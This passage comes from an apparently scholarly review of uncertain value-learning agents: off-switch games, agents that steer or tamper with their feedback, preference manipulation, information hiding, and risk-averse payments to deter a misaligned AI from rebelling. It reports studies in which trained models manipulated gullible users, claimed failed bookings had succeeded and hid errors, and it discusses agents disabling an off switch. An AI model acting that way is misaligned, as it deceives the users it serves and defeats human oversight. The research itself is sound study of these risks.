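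Only the risk-weighted agent will refuse an answer it is free to ignore. Suppose Alice says no to the promising hotel. If her error rate is q, the probability that she would like the hotel anyway is 0.9q/(0.1 + 0.8q). The risk-weighted agent would overrule her only if that probability were above 40 percent, which requires q to be above 6.9 percent. When q is between 2.0 and 6.9 percent, the agent knows it would obey a no, but it currently thinks obeying is worse than booking, so it prefers not to hear the answer. A risk-neutral agent would overrule her as soon as q passed 1.2 percent, the same rate at which it stops deferring, so it never has a reason to avoid the answer. By Good's theorem, the same is true of an agent with exponential utility.

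Ye's remedy is a resolute agent, which chooses a complete plan before it sees the evidence and then follows it. More evidence makes more plans available and removes none, so a resolute agent never has to refuse it. Campbell-Moore and Salow say that this rescues the value of evidence "somewhat trivially". Resoluteness also doesn't give Alice more control. With q at 4 percent, a resolute risk-weighted agent's best plan is to listen to her and book the hotel whatever she says.

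### Agents that learn before they ask

In the original game, the robot starts with a given belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier step in which the human sends the robot a set of her choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to form a belief about her whole utility function. It then chooses whether to make a new recipe, keep to the best one she knows, or propose the new one and let her decide.

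They find that the robot should always defer to a rational human if it is uncertain about her utility. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utility, it should never defer. If she sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how large her errors and its uncertainty are.

In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, robots learned in one of four ways. One kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. The other three kept an approximate measure of their uncertainty and sometimes deferred. Their decisions were similar even though some of the approximations were crude.

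Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues' irrational human, who deliberately chooses what is worst for her, is unrealistic. The objection doesn't affect the formula for the value of deferring, because with only two possible answers, a person who sometimes minimises her utility behaves exactly like one who sometimes makes a mistake. A stronger criticism is that the robot in the 2017 model never learns from the human's choices, so its belief about her error rate must come from elsewhere. A robot that learned her error rate from her choices could mistake unsettled preferences for errors, as described earlier, and would then ask her less often.

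Asking may also burden the human. Suppose Alice is infallible but each question is as bad for her as losing 1 unit. Rob should still ask about Russell's hotel, where the answer is worth 8, but he should book the promising hotel without asking, since the answer there is worth only 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues show that any burden is enough to stop a robot without uncertainty from deferring, even to a rational human.

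Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limit of their game, which is that the robot can learn about U only by letting the human use the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

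## What if the agent can influence what the human says or wants?

So far, the agent could affect how much it learned about θ, but not which way its estimate would move. Every earlier result relied on this. If an agent updates by Bayes' theorem, the average of the estimates it may hold after the next piece of evidence equals the estimate it holds now. For a goal A and possible evidence e,

Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = P(A),

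because the left-hand side adds up the probability that A is true over every e. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In the two-period models, m₁ has mean m whatever the first action was. A larger action can spread out the possible values of m₁, which is why probing can pay, but no action makes m₁ higher than m on average. An agent that could foresee a question raising its estimate should raise the estimate at once, without asking.

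### A leading question

Suppose an assistant thinks its user is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. Serving her true goal is worth 10 if it is A and 6 if it is B, and serving the wrong one is worth nothing. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should serve A, which is worth 5 on average. An honest question reveals her goal, so asking first raises the average to ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

A leading question gets the answer "A" 90 percent of the time, whatever the user wants. If the assistant can forecast this but takes every answer at face value, it values the question at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, and would give up as much as 1.6 to ask it instead of the honest question. But because the answer is unrelated to what the user wants, an assistant that follows it is right only half the time and averages 4.8, less than if it hadn't asked. An assistant that models the question correctly ignores the answer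 and serves A, which averages 5.

Some leading questions still carry information. Suppose a user with goal A always answers "A", and a user with goal B does so 80 percent of the time. The answer is again "A" 90 percent of the time, but an answer of "B" now proves that the goal is B.

| | Value if taken at face value | True value of following the answer | Value to a correct Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
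| Honest question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leading question | 9.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Partly leading question | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The face-value assistant goes wrong because it predicts answers with an accurate model but interprets them with one that overstates their reliability. It gives A a probability of 50 percent, yet it expects that probability to average 90 percent after it asks the leading question.

An assistant that was credulous in both respects would expect "A" half the time and see no advantage in the leading question, so it wouldn't plan to steer the evidence. A leading question would still mislead it, because the constancy of expected beliefs holds under the agent's own forecasts, which may be inaccurate. If designers trained this assistant on the rewards it recorded, it would find by trial and error that leading questions score 9.6, and could come to steer the evidence without planning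 to.

### Removing the incentive

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a robot that can make paperclips more easily than pencils. It words a question so that its supervisor will almost certainly answer "paperclips". An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt its feedback if it prefers an action because of the misleading feedback that action will produce. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent has no such incentive if it uses a single Bayesian model both to predict the feedback and to interpret it.

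However, engineers find it convenient to train the reward predictor, the component that infers the human's wishes, separately. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider other designs. In one, the agent judges its plans only by the feedback it already has. It gains nothing by steering later feedback, but it also ignores corrections it can foresee. If the agent had worked out that people object to stealing but its reward predictor did not yet reflect this, the agent might steal until somebody corrected it. If it realised that later feedback would change its goal, it would also have a reason to stop that feedback.

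Another design allows only policies under which the predictor's expected future belief equals its present belief. This test rules out the leading question, which would raise the predictor's belief in A from 50 to 90 percent. It can also rule out honest questions. If the assistant has read the user's notes and knows she wants B, an honest question will predictably lower that belief from 50 percent to zero. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that in some cases no policy may pass.

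Even the single Bayesian model can go wrong if the feedback is too simple. When feedback is only a number, a high rating for good work looks the same as a high rating that the agent has tampered with. Everitt and Hutter recommend feedback about situations other than the present one, such as comparisons between past events, because the agent can check one source against another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which replaces the 2018 report, distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It gives design principles that together remove the incentive for both.

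### Rigged and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that act on a reward function while still learning it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, while becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is the right career.

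A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h of what the agent did and saw. Armstrong and colleagues call the process uninfluenceable if these probabilities come from facts about the world. This means there must be a rule that gives P(R | μ) for every possible world μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent can then only find out which world it is in. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over all possible histories, is the same for every policy. This condition applies the constancy of expected beliefs to reward functions.

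If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The probability of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the career still depends on that choice.

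Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, defined over a larger set of possible worlds, that gives the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. The reward functions in this construction can be strange. In a world where both parents say "banker", the child's goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So a process that is uninfluenceable in this formal sense doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what its designers meant.

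A second theorem shows that a learning process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best agent gives up reward for certain, meaning that it chooses a policy sure to do worse than some other policy by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the parents will disagree, and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father by either career's reward function.

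Some manipulation is still possible when an agent can't change its expected beliefs about the goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants the other colour to win, without changing the colour it will play. Either way, White and Black each have a one-half probability of being the colour that should win, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent could win half its games by trying and lose all of them on purpose, reversing the goal would double its expected reward. The reversal leaves the probability of each goal unchanged but changes how the goal is correlated with the colour the agent plays.

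In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, which pursues the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary learner expects | Ordinary learner really gets | Counterfactual learner gets |
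|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination is equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears her. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and goes for the banker's money. It values that money at half of 10 because its belief hasn't changed. This learner is risk-neutral, unlike the risk-weighted agent that refuses evidence.

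The counterfactual method needs a good default policy, and the agent can't ask for information that the default would not have produced. The method also conflicts with letting people correct the agent as they go. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning does not protect the human from influence either. If an agent's goal is fixed as making her smile, nothing it does can affect what it learns about the goal, but it may still have a reason to drug her.

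### When the preference itself changes

Until now θ was fixed, and the agent could only distort the evidence about it. Suppose instead that the leading question persuades the user, so that afterwards she really wants A with probability 90 percent, whatever she wanted before. Asking it is then worth 9.6 by her new preferences, which is no longer an illusion, but still 4.8 by her original ones. A correct Bayesian agent can plan to change her preference in this way, because her preference tomorrow is a different quantity from her preference today. Once the agent has chosen its action, its expected belief about either preference is constant, but the action affects which preference she will have tomorrow.

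In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove, for a simple class of problems with an irreversible change of preference, that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it.

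A short planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more attention today but loses the user's trust. A system that considers only the next step always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead does not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Judging by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in or push the person away from them. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him unhappy. Judging by final preferences leaves the system free to change them. A stricter rule allows a policy only if every preference the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy this rule allows is doing nothing. Carroll and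 colleagues call such objectives "overly risk-averse", by which they mean biased towards inaction, not that the system has a curved utility function.

More evidence about Bob would not settle which preferences should count, because that is a moral question. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which most people would welcome the influence.

### Hiding information from the person it serves

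An assistant may also influence a person by controlling what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends the game with a shared reward to cases where neither player sees everything. An action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effects but give the human strictly more information.

An assistant is often more open when it shares the human's goals. In one example, the assistant installs software that works with probability one half, and it can switch on a log that shows whether the software works. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, she does best not to run it and gets nothing. With the log, she runs it only when the software works, for an average gain of 0.5, so the assistant switches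 the log on. An assistant trained to get good ratings may have an incentive to hide its errors instead.

But Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why even an assistant with the right goal might interfere. One is to pass on what it knows. If it can't speak to the human, it might remove incompatible versions from a list of software so that she picks one that works. Another is to learn her preferences. An assistant that needs to know which of two kinds of computer she prefers might disguise one of the machines on offer so that her choice reveals the answer. This probing is deceptive, and it's unnecessary if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

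The third reason is human error. Suppose one of two settings is better by 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the human makes more mistakes when the difference is small. From a full manual, she learns which setting is better and by how much. From a summary, she learns only which is better, so she treats the difference as its average, 4. Under the error model that Emmons and colleagues use, her expected gain is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

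Whether removing items from the list hides anything depends on what the human knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes in this broader sense, in which the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account. They also show that a human who knows the policy can keep her beliefs calibrated even if the assistant interferes, though few users know an assistant's policy that well. When her beliefs are calibrated, their expected value stays constant, so the assistant can leave her less certain but can't push her beliefs in a chosen direction on average.

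### Language models and human feedback

A language model's expected future belief doesn't reliably equal its current belief. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had another model rate how strongly six models believed a claim as they reasoned about it, then tested whether the initial belief predicted the direction of later changes. It should not, but in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher initial beliefs tended to be followed by more upward movement. On value-laden questions from an online debating forum, a starting belief 10 points higher predicted about one extra point of upward movement per step. Random errors in rating the initial belief would bias this measure downwards, so the real effect may be larger. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same standard, that coherent beliefs should not drift systematically, to a model that conditions on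 its own earlier answers.

These tests involve no human whom the agent could influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of conversations was followed by training on the ratings. In most settings, the model's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs if they wanted to hear that. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling.

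In one experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. After training, it often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers wrote signs of gullibility into the simulated users' descriptions.

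Evidence from real users suggests that their ratings can reward such behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a real wish to defer to Claude. Their data do not show that Claude learned the behaviour from ratings.

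Much sycophancy appears before models are trained on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and three of those four increases were in one model, OLMo 3. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence as mixed, since one group found sycophancy in models before any preference training and a later test on OpenAI's base models did not.

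A model that flatters because it was trained on flattering examples isn't steering its feedback. But Yang and colleagues' results don't contradict the booking experiment, because their models learned from published sets of better and worse answers. Williams and colleagues kept collecting ratings of their model's latest replies, so it had more chances to learn what pleased its users.

### Does risk aversion discourage steering?

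The assistant that takes answers at face value expects either 10 or 6 whether it asks the honest question or the leading one. The only difference is that the leading question makes 10 more likely. Any agent that prefers more to less will therefore choose the leading question, whatever its attitude to risk. The same is true of an agent that can actually change the user's goal and counts only her later preferences.

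Risk aversion can strengthen the incentive to ask the leading question, because a predictable answer looks safe. Compared with the honest question, the leading one raises the apparent average from 8 to 9.6 and lowers the apparent variance from 4 to 1.44. A risk-neutral assistant would give up 1.6 to ask it, and one with exponential utility and β = 0.5 would give up 1.88. If θ is fixed, a Bayesian assistant with a correct model of both questions prefers the honest one at any β, by Good's theorem, so the remedy in that case is a better model of the leading question.

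Risk aversion does help if manipulation is risky for the assistant. Suppose the user may notice that the question is leading and dismiss the assistant, leaving it with nothing, while the honest question carries no such risk. The risk-neutral assistant asks the leading question if the chance of detection is below 17 percent, but for a risk-averse assistant with β = 0.5 the limit is 1.7 percent.

This works only if honesty is the safer choice. Suppose a booking assistant has made an error. If it admits the error, the user rates it 10 or 2 with equal probability, depending on their mood. If it hides the error, the rating is always 5.5. A risk-neutral assistant admits the error because the average rating is 6. An assistant with β = 0.5 values that gamble at only 3.35, so it hides the error.

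The penalty must also last. If detection reduces the agent's reward by 8 once and steering continues to bring in an extra 1.6 a round, the agent recovers the loss after five rounds, even if detection is certain. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may accept early punishment if enough corrupted feedback will eventually corrupt its reward predictor. Better detection can also change the form of the manipulation. When Williams and colleagues used other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the harmful behaviour often decreased, but in some settings the model learned subtler ways to manipulate its users.

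## Do present AI systems behave like these agents, and should they be made risk-averse?

Developers do not build deployed language models as explicit Bayesian value learners. A language model learns to predict text, and further training on examples, ratings and rewards shapes its replies. Its designers don't give it a list of things the user might want, with a probability for each and a rule for revising them. Researchers sometimes add something similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, treats a clarifying question as a Bayesian update and values it by how far the answer moves the model's probability towards the user's true goal. We can judge how closely ordinary models resemble a value learner only from their behaviour. Researchers have measured how these models explore, whether they ask questions and how they choose between gambles.

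### Exploring

Language models tend to settle on an option too early. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compared them with simple programs that divide their tries between exploring and using what they have found. The simple programs scored higher on every task, however many tries they had. In a search for the highest point of a landscape, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often got stuck at a local peak and spent most of its remaining tries nearby.

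*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a task in which a model delegates work to one of two peers, A or the less capable B, in each of 50 rounds. A standard exploration rule called UCB, which favours options it has tried less often, mostly chose A and occasionally tried B. The language models usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds. In many of the 30 runs, they committed to B and never switched.

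These findings are relevant to probing. A myopic Bayesian agent can make the same mistake, because one unlucky result may lead it to avoid the better peer permanently. But the experiments don't show why the models stopped exploring. A risk-averse agent might also avoid the less familiar peer. Varying the size and frequency of the payoffs would help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody did this.

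Sometimes a model explores little because it relies too heavily on its prior. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the options in a bandit problem meaningful names. The models then explored less, which helped when the names fitted the rewards and hurt severely when they didn't. An agent that is nearly certain has little to gain from exploring, so exploring less would be correct if the names were reliable enough to justify that certainty.

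### Asking

A model can also learn what a user wants by asking her. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. They ask for clarification even less often when they have retrieved documents to work from, whether or not the question is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists earlier tests with similar results. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations went on. In another, agents made up missing details for their tools instead of asking for them.

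Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much a user's answers help AI agents. They removed one or two pieces of information, such as which file to use, from the agents' tasks and let the agents question a simulated user. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded at least once in three attempts on every original task, partly because the researchers had selected tasks it could do. With two pieces of information missing, its success rate fell to 38.7 percent, but it rose to 80.6 percent when the model could ask the user. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models asked too little.

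Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the harm from interruption, delay and lost trust. The simulated user knows the missing facts, so she is close to the infallible human of the off-switch game. Whatever its attitude to risk, an agent should ask her if those harms are small. An agent that asks too little is therefore failing to seek useful information rather than hedging.

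Agents that write long research reports show the same weakness. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three junior researchers who had reworded their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The team then gave three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, test questions with similar details removed. The reports met the original needs less well, although their citations remained about as accurate. The agents filled the gaps with assumptions from their training, and often carried on without asking even when they noticed that something was missing.

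This resembles acting on the most probable reward function, which can be worse than maximising the mean reward. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points on tasks with unclear goals.

Prompting models to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. In Li, Wu and Meng's experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), models prompted this way either questioned every request or asked something too vague to help. Training works better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about software tasks. Its questions led to the same success rate as GPT-5's, 36.8 percent, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

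### Choosing between gambles

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They looked for the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. They did not say what the tokens could be used for, but they varied who would receive them.

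| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The sure amounts rise in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model that takes the sure payment in a tie scores 9.5, and one that takes the gamble in a tie scores 10.5. Llama's scores may therefore reflect only how it breaks ties. Opus, Kimi and GLM were more cautious on behalf of a human, by more than tie-breaking can explain. Four of the nine models made no meaningful distinction between recipients.

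Newer models are generally closer to risk neutrality. In the main GPT series, the switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models could usually calculate the average payoff too, but the details of a story more often led them to choose against it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found across 50 models that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion. Both findings can be true, since much else in training changes between generations.

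Larger stakes make some models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered models gambles in dollars that paid either half or one and a half times their average. When the average was $10, Opus 5 would give up about 5 percent of it to avoid the risk. When the average was $10 million, Opus 5 would give up about 15 percent, Sonnet 5 about 24 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8 percent. Assuming no wealth besides the payoff, these last three discounts correspond to a relative risk aversion of about 1.1, 1.9 and 0.6, compared with 1 for a logarithmic investor.

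Some choices that look risk-averse may have another explanation. In one scenario, an AI could choose to have 14 of every 100 decisions free from human review, or take an even chance of having 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and explained, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." If that is true, it had no reason to want the gamble's higher average, whatever its attitude to risk. But a model's explanation may not be its real reason. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude a newer model, Opus 5.5, from their comparison because it refused so many questions, including all of those about tokens for itself.

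These experiments measure the curvature that hedging requires, but they can't detect hedging, because a model learns nothing between gambles. A proper test would let a model choose its stake in a gamble with unknown odds, show it the result whatever it had staked, and then repeat the gamble with the same odds. Comparing its first stake with its stake in a one-round version would show whether it departs from its myopic policy.

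### Paying an AI not to rebel

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies should train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take 40 dollars for certain over a half-chance of 100 dollars. They recommend exponential utility over the AI's own wealth w, measured in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

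With their example value of α = 0.01, the half-chance of 100 dollars is worth 38 dollars.

Their main argument concerns an AI that turns out misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose it thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and bring it enormous wealth, while a failed one would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects people to keep their promise of x dollars with probability q. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most p, and it will cooperate if q(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than p. If q is greater than p, this means

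x > (1/α) × ln[q/(q − p)].

With p at 50 percent and q at 51 percent, an offer of 394 dollars is enough for the risk-averse AI. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98 percent of what it could gain by rebelling. Small payments are also easier to promise credibly, and they give the AI little power. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying misaligned AIs to reveal their goals, or to do safety research they might otherwise sabotage.

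Their main claim about aligned systems is that risk aversion would preserve their usefulness. Hedge fund traders are usually risk-averse about their own money, but their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. An AI's payments could be designed to do the same.

The most serious limit is that no offer works if the AI thinks success is more likely than payment. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs, which are less sure of success, will probably come first and could help align the stronger ones. Risk aversion would then give people more time, and its value would depend on how well they used that time.

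Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, an AI can either steal 10 dollars with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars. It would cooperate at α = 0.01 but steal if α were above about 0.07.

A third objection is that even a well-meaning AI might disobey. An AI that cares about human welfare, and is extremely risk-averse about it, may refuse a very beneficial instruction that slightly raises the risk of catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment doesn't completely solve this. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and prefer an AI that follows instructions within limits.

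An AI might also reason its way out of risk aversion. Someone who rejects a single favourable bet may accept a hundred of them because luck evens out, as the agent with square-root utility did earlier. This argument fails for an agent with exponential utility when the bets are independent, because an agent that rejects each bet also rejects the whole set.

### Does caution learned at low stakes last?

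Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power, so its risk aversion would have to carry over from small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The options included a good chance of a modest payment, which represented cooperation, and a smaller chance of an enormous payment, which represented rebellion.

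The untrained model cooperated about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent after training on worked examples of risk-averse answers. The rate was the same when the examples included questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave a rate of 52 percent, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, gave 39 percent. The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, and in Gemma and Llama models.

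The carry-over is substantial, but Zhang and colleagues say it is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If repeated choices were independent, a model that cooperated 70 percent of the time would have less than a 3 percent chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The test also used imaginary prizes, so it doesn't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. They then tested the models on questions in other formats, such as having the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen models made the intended risk-averse choice at least 90 percent of the time, compared with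 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original question format. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

The training had side effects. One Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. Exponential utility does not require this change, which could discourage useful probing.

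### The AI's resources or the user's reward?

Thornley and MacAskill's α applies to the AI's own wealth, but β in the two-period model applies to the total reward of the person the AI serves. In the earlier models, a positive β makes the assistant do less when it learns passively, and makes it more willing to ask when it would otherwise just act. The effect of β on experimentation depends on the payoffs.

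The effect of α depends on how the AI is paid. If its wage is fixed, α has no effect on how it serves the user. If it would lose that wage after a visible mistake, it has a reason to ask about everything and try nothing new, even if it is risk-neutral. If it receives a share s of the user's total benefit G, its utility is 1 − exp(−αsG), so it behaves exactly like an assistant with β = αs. For example, if α is 0.01 and s is one percent, β is 0.0001 per dollar of benefit.

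To make the AI risk-neutral about the user's benefit, its pay has to rise faster than the benefit does. Let g be the benefit as a fraction of the largest possible one. A payment of

w = −ln(1 − g)/α

gives the AI a utility of exactly g, so it maximises the expected benefit. At α = 0.01, it would earn 69 dollars for half the maximum benefit, 230 for 90 percent and 461 for 99 percent. Thornley and MacAskill propose the same principle for training, with payments that make the AI's expected utility rise in line with its expected reward. This requires an accurate measure of the benefit. If the AI is paid according to the user's ratings instead, it has a reason to steer them.

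Training may not separate the two kinds of risk aversion. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, caution about the AI's own money carried over weakly to money for another user. This counts as the desired result in the tests, but such caution could make an assistant much less useful. With α = 0.01 applied to a user's savings, an assistant would choose $70 for certain over a 50% chance of $10,000 for her.

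A shared unknown also raises the price of a deal. In the earlier example, people either keep their promise or don't, and the AI needs an offer of 394 dollars. Suppose they instead promise ten payments, and the AI thinks they will make each one with an independent probability of 51 percent. Ignoring the delay between payments, the AI then needs only about 14 dollars per payment, or 141 in total. If one unknown, such as the developer's honesty, determines all ten, the risk doesn't average out and the total returns to 394. A record of kept promises lowers the price by giving the AI evidence about that unknown.

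### Whose attitude to risk should it have?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this question with two people choosing a restaurant. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable new place more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the new place and are certain of getting one at the mediocre place. Nate tries the new place, while Kate

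 chooses the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their values and probabilities would make the same choice for both, and one of them would be unhappy with it.

If going without dinner has a value of zero, curved utility can't explain Kate's choice, because the values already measure how much she would enjoy each meal. Risk-weighted utility can explain it, because if she treats a 50 percent chance as only 25 percent, the new restaurant would have to be more than four times as good as the alternative to be worth trying.

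Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. As a proxy, it represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. If it is instead an off-the-shelf tool, developers should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. The paper compares these roles with human professions. A personal assistant works out the terms with the client, while a lawyer must also follow professional rules. Developers have duties to users and to society, and an agent that takes reckless risks could harm people who never agreed to them.

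The proxy role seems right for choices that mainly affect the user, since she bears the consequences. Her attitude to risk then belongs in the reward, as it did for the assistant that managed a user's savings. But that attitude is hard to learn. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's answers to hypothetical gambles don't predict their actual choices. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models choose reasonably for a described person in simple situations but do worse in complex ones.

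Some models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study were more cautious for humans, which may reflect an assumption that people dislike risk or a general rule of being careful with other people's property. Telling the models that the recipient is risk-neutral would help separate these explanations, because the extra caution should disappear only under the first.

A developer also faces a risk that no single user does. If one model serves a million people and misjudges them all in the same way, its errors don't average out across users, just as the investor's error about μ doesn't average out across years. Even if each user would accept their own share of the risk, the developer or the public may have good reason to limit the total.
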